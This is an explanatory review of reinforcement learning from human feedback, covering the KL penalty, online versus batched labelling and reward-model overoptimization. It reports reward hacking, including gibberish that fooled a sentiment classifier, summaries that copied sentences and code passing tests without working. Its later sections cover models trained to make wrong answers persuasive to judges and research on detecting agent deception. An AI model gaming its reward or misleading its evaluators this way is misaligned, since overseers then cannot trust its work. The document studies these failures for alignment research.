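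Another approach leaves the judge's view as it is and corrects for it afterwards. Given what the judge believed, the training method can credit the approval to that belief. If the judge approves of a hovering hand because they believe it is grasping an object, the method should raise the reward for grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples, giving the method the simulated judge's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary preference learning had failed in all four. In the remaining version, successful installations looked the same to the judge whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so no label could show which policy was better.

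Lang and Forré extend the idea from beliefs about everything that happened to beliefs about a few features, which is closer to how people think. In one of their examples, a person scores pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one. If that is the only flawed piece, the scores are consistent with the person either liking or hating security flaws. A second flawed piece resolves this if the person notices its flaw. Suppose the person gives 2 to the first piece, which seems valid, and −3 to the second, which is valid but visibly flawed. The flaw is then worth −5, so the method can correct the first piece's score to −3, even though the person never found its flaw.

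For the grasping robot, this suggests that judges should see at least some clips in which the gap between hand and ball is obvious. But the method also requires knowing which clips fooled the judge, and in practice nobody has a complete list of a person's beliefs. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to approximate those beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use other models to check language-model agents. One model reads the full record of what the agent did and looks for deception, and a fixed verifier checks its accusations before the agent loses any reward. In their experiments, this reduced deception more than the earlier methods they compared it with. Their guarantee of honest behaviour holds only if the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving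 and the verifier's errors are too small to make a false accusation score better than a true one.

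## Why did language-model training use a penalty instead of continual reward updates?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the method from the Atari games to language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of video clips. At first the researchers kept collecting labels during training, as the Atari teams had, but this was hard to run, and they soon updated the reward model much less often. Between updates they relied on a KL penalty, which reduces the reward more as the policy's output probabilities move further from those of the language model it started as. The penalty was practical because that starting model could already write fluent text, while the Atari agents had no comparable model to start from.

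### Where the penalty came from

The penalty came from work on generating music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 melodies. Its own melodies wandered and kept repeating the same note, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key. They didn't trust the rules to capture everything that makes a melody pleasant, so they also kept a fixed copy of the original network and reduced the reward as the new network's note probabilities moved away from the copy's.

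The share of notes in over-repeated stretches fell from 63% to almost none, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. The researchers also trained a network on the rules alone, without the penalty. This network kept almost nothing of what the original had learned from real songs. The original gave the new network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options.

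Jaques and colleagues also generated molecules, written as strings of letters. The model could earn a high reward by repeating "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added deductions for both by hand. The final model still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because the original model also gave carbon a high probability. A penalty for diverging from the original model does little to prevent an exploit that the original model already gives a high probability.

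Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the penalty to train chatbots on a fixed set of recorded conversations. The reward came from signs that the user was enjoying the chat, such as cheerful replies and a longer conversation. They explained that an agent that overestimates an unfamiliar action normally corrects the mistake by trying the action. With fixed data it can't do this, so the mistake stays, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the data cover least. A policy trained on a frozen reward model has much the same problem. The penalty kept the chatbot close to a pretrained dialogue model, and so to replies that the recordings were likely to cover.

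### How the penalty works

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined the penalty with a reward model trained on preference labels. Christiano, who had led the 2017 work, was a co-author. The team started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Labellers picked the best of four possible texts for each prompt.

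For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy trained on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward, $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and $\rho(y|x)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithms are natural, so the difference between them is in nats. The average difference over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

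Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy has made an answer with a predicted reward of 3 more likely by 20 nats than it was under the pretrained model. The answer's reward after the penalty is 3 − 0.1 × 20, or 1. An answer with a predicted reward of 2 that has become only 5 nats more likely gets 1.5, so training with the penalty favours it. An increase of 20 nats makes an answer about 485 million times as likely, but in an answer of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), this takes an average increase of only about 50% in each token's probability.

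The policy with the highest average $R$ has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This follows from rewriting the average of $R$ as a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so no other policy can do better than $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference. The pretrained model supplies the prior probability of each answer, and the reward acts as evidence that raises or lowers it. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time.

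The formula also shows how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose the pretrained model gives a sensible continuation a log probability of −30 and gibberish −150. The reward model wrongly scores the gibberish 8 and the sensible text 2. The table shows each log probability plus $r/\beta$. The optimal policy is more likely to produce the text with the higher total.

| $\beta$ | Sensible text | Gibberish |
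|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −70 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 70 | 250 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gibberish almost never appears, even though its predicted reward is four times as high. At 0.02, it makes up most of the output. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ automatically instead of fixing it. They set a target KL divergence of 10 nats for one task and 6 for another, and raised $\beta$ by up to 2% at each update if the policy had exceeded the target.

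### What the policy wrote without it

To see what happens without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from books, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They had trained the classifier on Amazon reviews to score how positive a text was. After a passage about a woman's love for a man, the policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It wrote the same thing after the other passages they printed. The classifier gave such text an average score of 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

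They also replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output. The text became slightly more varied and was still gibberish.

In this work, the penalty was part of the task definition as well as a safeguard. People judging the continuations were told to choose the most positive or most vividly descriptive one, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A policy can write fluently and still produce terrible text. In one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still stayed close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

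### Why the Atari agents had no equivalent

Most Atari agents began with random play, so keeping them close to their starting policy would have kept them from learning. If a game has 18 joystick actions and the reference policy chooses among them uniformly at random, a policy that always takes the same action has a KL divergence from the reference of log 18, or about 2.9 nats, at every step. The policy would therefore receive the same penalty whether that action was good or bad.

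A penalty for leaving random play therefore amounts to a bonus for varied behaviour, which the 2017 agents already had. That bonus gives no information about which behaviour is sensible, and it didn't prevent gibberish in the language experiments.

A pretrained language model is a much better reference. It has learned from a huge amount of human writing and gives a probability to any text, including text that no labeller has seen. It gives gibberish a low probability even if the reward model has never trained on it. The policy can also improve a lot while staying close to the pretrained model, which already produces some good answers, so training only has to make them more common.

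The closest thing in Atari to the reference used in language-model training was the set of expert recordings that Ibarz and colleagues gave their agents in 2018. Those agents started from competent play, but the recordings covered only the situations the expert had met. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty on simulated robots and it failed, but it also used a much weaker reference than language-model training did.

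### Online labels in 2019

Before the penalty replaced online updating, Ziegler and colleagues used the two together and tested what online labels added. In the offline version, they collected all the labels on text from the pretrained model and then froze the reward model. In the online version, labellers kept judging the current policy's text. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy wrote two million texts, compared with 500 updates in a 2018 Atari run. Labels came fastest at the start, and three-quarters of the labels collected during training had arrived by the halfway point.

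They then asked people which policy's text was better. Both versions had the same number of labels and used the penalty.

| Task | Labels | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online labels made no real difference on style tasks. The researchers suggest this is because these tasks need very little data. A pretrained model can already recognise sentiment, so a few thousand labels are enough to show it which sentiment people want.

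Online training seemed to help with summaries, but it is unclear how much. The paper's introduction gives the preference on Reddit posts as 71%, while its results section gives 64%. On ROUGE, an automatic score for overlap with a human-written summary, online training gained about 3 points on news articles and almost nothing on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap could be largely noise, because results vary a lot between runs and they couldn't afford to repeat runs that needed human labels.

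Their other results support the warning. On Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels should not make summaries worse, so differences of this size can evidently arise by chance. Online training's advantage was only somewhat larger, though it appeared on both sets of summaries. The researchers also noticed that the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

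They had three complaints about collecting labels online:

- **Software.** Labelling, reward model training and policy training all had to run together as one system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.
- **Debugging.** It was hard to change one part at a time. The team often had to switch to offline training to find a fault, then switch back.
- **Label quality.** Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, had to check their work almost immediately. By the time it identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model.

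The researchers tried several times to train the reward model and policy as a single network, which might have helped the reward model keep up with the policy. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and two million texts for the policy, and they couldn't get a shared network to do both jobs well.

### The summaries that copied

Label quality turned out to be a serious problem. The policies trained with 60,000 online labels became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries straight from the article, and 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries straight from the post. They selected which sentences to copy and usually skipped greetings and other preamble.

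Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts. But they preferred a program that copied the first three sentences to the trained policy 60% of the time for news and 55% for Reddit posts.

Copying did make summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries contained only statements supported by the original. For the pretrained model, the figure was six of each. In their instructions, the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so copying may have been the easiest way for the policy to meet those instructions.

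This doesn't explain why labellers rejected accurate summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labellers were checking for copied sentences, which is much faster than checking facts. Agreement rates also suggest that the labellers shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time but with researchers only 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time.

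Neither the penalty nor continual reward updates could have prevented this copying. A sentence copied from the article is fluent and on topic, so a pretrained model doesn't give it an especially low probability, and the penalty is small. More labels from the same people would only have reinforced the copying. As with OpenAI's grasping robot, the reward model had learned the labellers' preferences correctly.

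The amount of copying depended on the starting model. When the researchers trained the language model to imitate human-written summaries before using preference labels, it copied only 30% of sentences for news and 6% for Reddit posts, but its summaries were less accurate and labellers liked them less.

### Larger batches, fewer updates

After this experience, Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches. They would label one batch, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and only then label text from the new policy. This leaves time to check the labels and lets researchers work on one part of the system at a time.

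Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) carried out the plan on Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using larger models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They sent large batches of comparisons to labellers and retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. They then kept the reward model frozen while the policy wrote a million summaries. Over the project they collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained four successive versions of the reward model. They followed no fixed schedule and filled each batch with summaries from whichever policies seemed most useful at the time.

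The slower pace let the researchers supervise the labellers much more closely. They trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls and dismissed those who did worst. In one check, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Stiennon and colleagues kept the KL penalty, measured from the starting model, which had learned to imitate human-written summaries. They say the penalty stops the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model trained on. Their final policies used a $\beta$ of 0.05 and ended 14 and 18 nats from the starting model, so the average deductions were 0.7 and 0.9 points.

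The distance is very sensitive to $\beta$. With an earlier reward model, the policy moved 3.8 nats at a $\beta$ of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19 at 0.05, so halving $\beta$ increased the distance fivefold. The setting also matters a lot because labellers came to dislike the summaries once the policy had moved far enough.

Even with labelling done in batches, the labels took thousands of hours, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, or 320 days on a single graphics processor. By comparison, a whole Atari run in 2017 cost about $25 in computing. Retraining the larger policy after every small batch of labels would have been hard to justify.

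### Updates became slower but did not stop

Some language-model researchers still updated their reward models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest models and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic mixed the new labels with the old ones, trained new reward models, and used them to train new policies. It called this "online" training, although each round began with new models instead of continuing with the old ones.

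New labels were collected during training for the same reason as in Atari. Early policies write mostly mediocre replies, so early labels mostly cover those. The reward model therefore becomes less reliable as scores rise, and training moves the policy toward higher scores. Labeling replies from the best current policy adds data in that higher range.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the new labels helped because they were fresh or only because they added data. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models, and another using the same number of comparisons, split equally among early models, models whose replies an earlier reward model had selected, and models from the weekly rounds. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is better evidence for fresh labels than the 2019 comparison, though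 it still compares only one run of each kind.

Weekly updates did not make the reward model fully reliable, and its predictions still didn't match crowdworkers' ratings of the policies. Its task was also getting harder, because good replies are harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between replies from early models, but only 67% of those between replies from the weekly rounds. Another concern was that reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, which leaves labellers less to compare. Anthropic partly avoided this by letting crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

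Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001, one-fiftieth of the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the initial policy, so the average deduction was less than 0.1. In their reward model, a 0.1 difference in score between two replies means that the higher-scoring one has a 52.5% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% if the scores were equal. The penalty therefore can't have been this system's main protection against exploitation.

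Meta also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in rounds. According to *Llama 2* (2023), new batches of labels allowed Meta to train better reward models, and it produced five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. At first, each version learned only from samples from the one before it. Later versions also used the best samples from earlier rounds.

Outside the large companies, frequent updates were less common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated labelling as effective but expensive and slow. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that Anthropic and Meta had not released all their data, models and training details, and offers a reproducible recipe. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes very large batches in its theory of repeated labelling because updating a language model costs so much.

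### Limiting errors and correcting them

The penalty and new labels protect against exploitation in different ways. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the pretrained model. Answer A has a true reward of 1, but the reward model gives it 3. Answer B has a true reward of 2, and the reward model scores it correctly.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer A about 22,000 times as often as answer B. With $\beta$ at 1, it gives A only 2.7 times as often. No value of $\beta$ makes B the more common answer, because the penalty doesn't change the reward model's ranking. A stronger penalty also makes the policy learn less from the labels that are right.

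If new labels lower the predicted reward of answer A from 3 to 1, B ranks above A. With $\beta$ back at 0.1, the policy gives B 22,000 times as often as A. But, as in Atari, labels can correct the predicted reward of A only once the policy has started giving that answer. The penalty applies from the first step of training and discourages strange text that no labeller has seen.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) works out when the penalty gives enough protection. It compares online training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In online training, the current policy generates new text and a fixed reward model scores it, but people add no new labels. DPO, a popular method, fits the policy directly to a fixed set of labelled answers, without a separate reward model or new text from the policy.

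Their analysis depends on coverage, or how well the reference model's answers represent those of the new policy. They measure it by the largest value, over all answers, of

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which plays the part of $\rho$ above. A large value means that the policy often gives an answer that the reference model, and therefore the labelled data, would rarely contain. The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues proved for learned rewards depends on a similar ratio.

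Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every policy. Without that bound, DPO can't guarantee a good result, and its policy can even end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The online method needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. It can keep its policy within that distance because it measures the penalty on the policy's own new answers, including answers that are not in the labelled data.

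A small KL divergence isn't enough by itself, because it is an average. Suppose the policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and that answer is 100 nats more likely than under the reference model. It adds only 0.01 × 100, or 1 nat, to the KL divergence. The answer may therefore barely affect the penalty, even if the reward model is badly wrong about it. So Song and colleagues have to assume that the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's stays reasonably small, as well as the KL divergence.

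Their proof supports measuring the penalty on new text, but it doesn't show that new text can replace new labels. They leave methods that collect new labels to later work. Based on their finding, they also extended DPO with a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled text. The combined method did better than ordinary DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on general chat tests.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

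Training on human preferences still usually combines a penalty with continual reward updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a KL penalty in its standard description of the method. It also says that companies usually keep updating their reward models, preference data and test prompts after the first pass.

Much of the recent progress in reasoning, however, came from training without a preference reward model. A program can check a policy's answer to a maths problem with a known solution, and can check its code by running tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such rewards to train its R1-Zero model in 2025. It avoided a neural reward model because a policy might exploit one during long training, and because retraining the reward model would take more computing and complicate the system. Both problems had troubled preference learning since 2017. Checkable rewards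 solve them only for tasks with checkable answers, and even then the policy's code may pass the tests without solving the problem.

Some of these methods also dropped the KL penalty. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, much as the Atari agents did. Dropping the penalty is also less risky when the reward comes from a checker, since the policy can't raise its reward by finding text that a neural network misjudges.

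Some researchers have returned to updating the reward model and policy together when training on preferences. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a method from Google DeepMind that updates both after every batch of 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline method that used 200,000. They extrapolate that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold with a million labels.

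Frequent updates account for only part of the gain, because the method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which answers to compare. Christiano and colleagues had tried something similar in 2017, with mixed results.

The method keeps a KL penalty but measures it from a moving reference, an average of the policy's own recent weights. Because this reference follows the policy, the penalty restrains how fast the policy changes, rather than how far it moves in total, as it would with a fixed reference. Over a long run the policy can end up far from where it began, so the method depends more on new labels to correct the reward model during training.

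Joint training was still unstable. Asghari and colleagues report that the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after a certain number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results. The training signal is normally the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, minus one half. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal.

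As in most of the Atari runs, a program supplied the labels in these experiments. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the policy, and was trained on real human feedback. It also graded the final policies. It produces labels instantly and without careless mistakes, so the experiments don't show whether the method would avoid the problems with human labels that Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019.

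## Which findings recurred in language models, and which did not?

The central Atari failure, in which predicted reward climbs while quality falls, recurred in 2020 when OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could train a policy against a frozen reward model before that model's scores became useless. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by people.

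Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually policies with higher predicted reward produced summaries that people liked less. Language-model researchers call this overoptimization, meaning training against a reward model past the point where true reward starts to fall.

One policy, 250 nats from the starting model, began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Most of the published samples call somebody stubborn or something similar, mention something "negatively effecting" something else, and end with a misspelt plea for help. The policy had apparently found phrases that the reward model overvalued and used them regardless of what the post was about. The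 samples still convey the rough gist of each post.

Over-optimization also affected a metric that was not learned. When the researchers picked summaries by ROUGE, an automatic overlap score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used their reward models.

### A larger reward model as the judge

Measuring overoptimization with people requires many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting them by using a version of the Atari oracle. Text has no game score, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimized policies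 against the smaller models.

As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose smoothly, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning closely follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the score rises and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The formula implies a slow decline after the peak, with the gain disappearing only at $e$ times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. For example, a policy that peaks at 20 nats would return to its starting quality at about 148 nats.

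Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the value of new labels. If a policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by $\beta d \log k$ according to the formula. Three stages would slightly more than double the gain that a single reward model allows at its peak. This agrees with the Atari finding that labelling during training helps, but it is only a calculation, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances covered in each stage can be added together.

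The gold model, like the Atari oracle, can't be fooled the way a person can. Gao and colleagues give OpenAI's grasping robot as an example of a failure their set-up doesn't capture.

They also found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

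$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

This is easiest to see in their simplified model, where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve and labelling a pair gives no information about other answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so on average the policy can't do better than the best of those. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt, the gain is at most about 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4 with a million.

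In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels, and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gains well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. But $\log M$ fitted almost as well for that model, at 0.990, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

The new result suggests that how far a policy can safely move should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so going from 600 labels to 300,000 would only about double that distance. Aouad and colleagues tested this by choosing among answers from a fixed model and by reweighting them. They didn't train policies or use human labels.

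### Accurate reward models that disagree

Tien and colleagues' simulated robots failed even though their reward models predicted held-out preferences well. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5, changing only the random seed, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and model size.

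The 25 models were about equally accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% on held-out labels, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both the summarising and the assistant task. Each model also scored its own choices higher than the other models did, and reinforcement learning made the disagreements larger. Since the models contradict one another, some must be wrong in ways that held-out accuracy did not detect.

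The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues had a milder flaw of this kind, a bias towards length. They had people improve existing summaries with small edits. When the improved version was shorter, the reward model scored it above the original only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Consistent with this bias, the trained policies wrote longer summaries than people had. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries by about 5 points, which left most of the policies' advantage in place.

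Averaging several reward models had removed exploitation in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models on language models, again scoring the results with a gold model. They compared the plain average with two more conservative rules, one that takes the lowest of the five scores and one that deducts a penalty when the scores vary.

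Suppose the five models give a bad answer scores of 6, 1, 0, 0 and −2, and all give a good answer 0.8. The bad answer ranks higher on the average, at 1.0. The first cautious rule uses the lowest score, which is −2 for the bad answer, so the good answer ranks higher. The second subtracts half the variance from the average, which lowers the bad answer to −2.6 and also ranks the good answer higher.

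When the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization, even with a quarter of the labels reversed. In reinforcement learning, they only reduced it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without a noticeable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

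Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but that policies still exploited errors every member shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. A shared error probably also explains why averaging an ensemble's predictions didn't prevent the endless Pong volleys of 2017.

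Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If $J$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error only to 77% of a single model's, compared with 45% if the errors were independent. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring it below 71%.

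They also prove that the models' own scores can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every model adds 2 points for a bulleted list. The scores would be the same if lists made answers 2 points better, so only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result for training. As the ensemble grows, the policy moves towards what the models reward on average, including any bias they share.

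### Did language models learn to mislead their judges?

The grasping robot learned to look successful to the people judging it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval teaches language models to do the same, using two tasks whose correct answers the researchers knew.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another on a general reward model built from chat preferences. In the programming task, judges had ten minutes and could run the code. The reward, a simple stand-in for human checking, was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

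Training hardly improved correctness on either task, but judges approved of the answers more often. The table shows the changes in approval in percentage points, and the values of the other two measures before and after training.

| Task and reward | Approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
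| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that judges found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed them all. Judges put in no less effort, spending 558 seconds on average on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original's.

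Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the reading task's set-up had made misleading answers likely. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was true. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

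They repeated the training with the general reward model, supplying the full passages to both networks. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and predicted reward no longer rose while correctness fell. When they put the missing-passage problems back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. The newer model or the reasoning must therefore account for part of the difference.

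Wen and colleagues defend their set-up in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real judges rarely have time to check a long source, and they note that common training software also shortens its inputs.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so their critique doesn't overturn those results. It does change how to interpret the reading results, because a reward model that can't see the passage is much like the robot reward model that received no information about the food. The reading results show that training can make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward model can't check them, but they are weak evidence that well-built training does so by default. The critique affects the programming result less. About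 a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Later evidence from a different experiment points in the same direction. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These results do not measure whether anyone believed what the model wrote.

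### What differs between the two settings

The early failures recurred, but usually in a milder form. Several differences could explain this, and researchers have isolated few of them.

| Difference | Atari | Language models | Does an experiment isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random play, or imitation of an expert | Pretrained, already fluent | No |
| Reward model | Small image network | Pretrained language model | Partly: size and pretraining seed, but only among pretrained models |
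| Timing of reward | Every step, so an agent can collect it repeatedly | One score per answer | No |
| Course of the failure | Collapse in three of nine games | Gradual rise and fall | No; this is a result to explain |
| Yardstick | Game score over training steps | Human or gold score over KL divergence | Partly: two optimisation methods compared |

A fluent starting policy probably helps, because most of what it writes resembles the text that labellers have judged. But a better starting policy doesn't necessarily reduce exploitation. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, yet both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between predicted and gold scores. Both were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't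 cover a policy that starts by writing random text.

Gao and colleagues found a gradual decline even without a KL penalty, which they set to zero in nearly all their runs. When they did add a penalty, it worked like stopping training early, and policies at a given distance had the same gold score with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their learning algorithm also limits how much the policy changes at each update, which may have slowed the decline.

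The timing of reward is a more plausible explanation for the sudden collapses in Atari. In Hero, an agent could collect the mistaken reward for a near miss repeatedly within a game. A summarising policy receives a single score for the whole summary, so it can reuse a high-scoring phrase in the next summary but can't collect a separate reward each time it repeats the phrase within one. To test this explanation, researchers could give an Atari agent one predicted score per game, or a language model a new score after every sentence, and leave everything else unchanged.

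The two sets of curves are hard to compare using distance from the starting policy, because different methods move a policy by very different amounts for the same benefit. Picking the best of 60,000 answers moves a policy only about 10 nats from its start, while reinforcement learning moves it much further for a similar gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against predicted reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. A distance that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another, and an even worse guide for a game.

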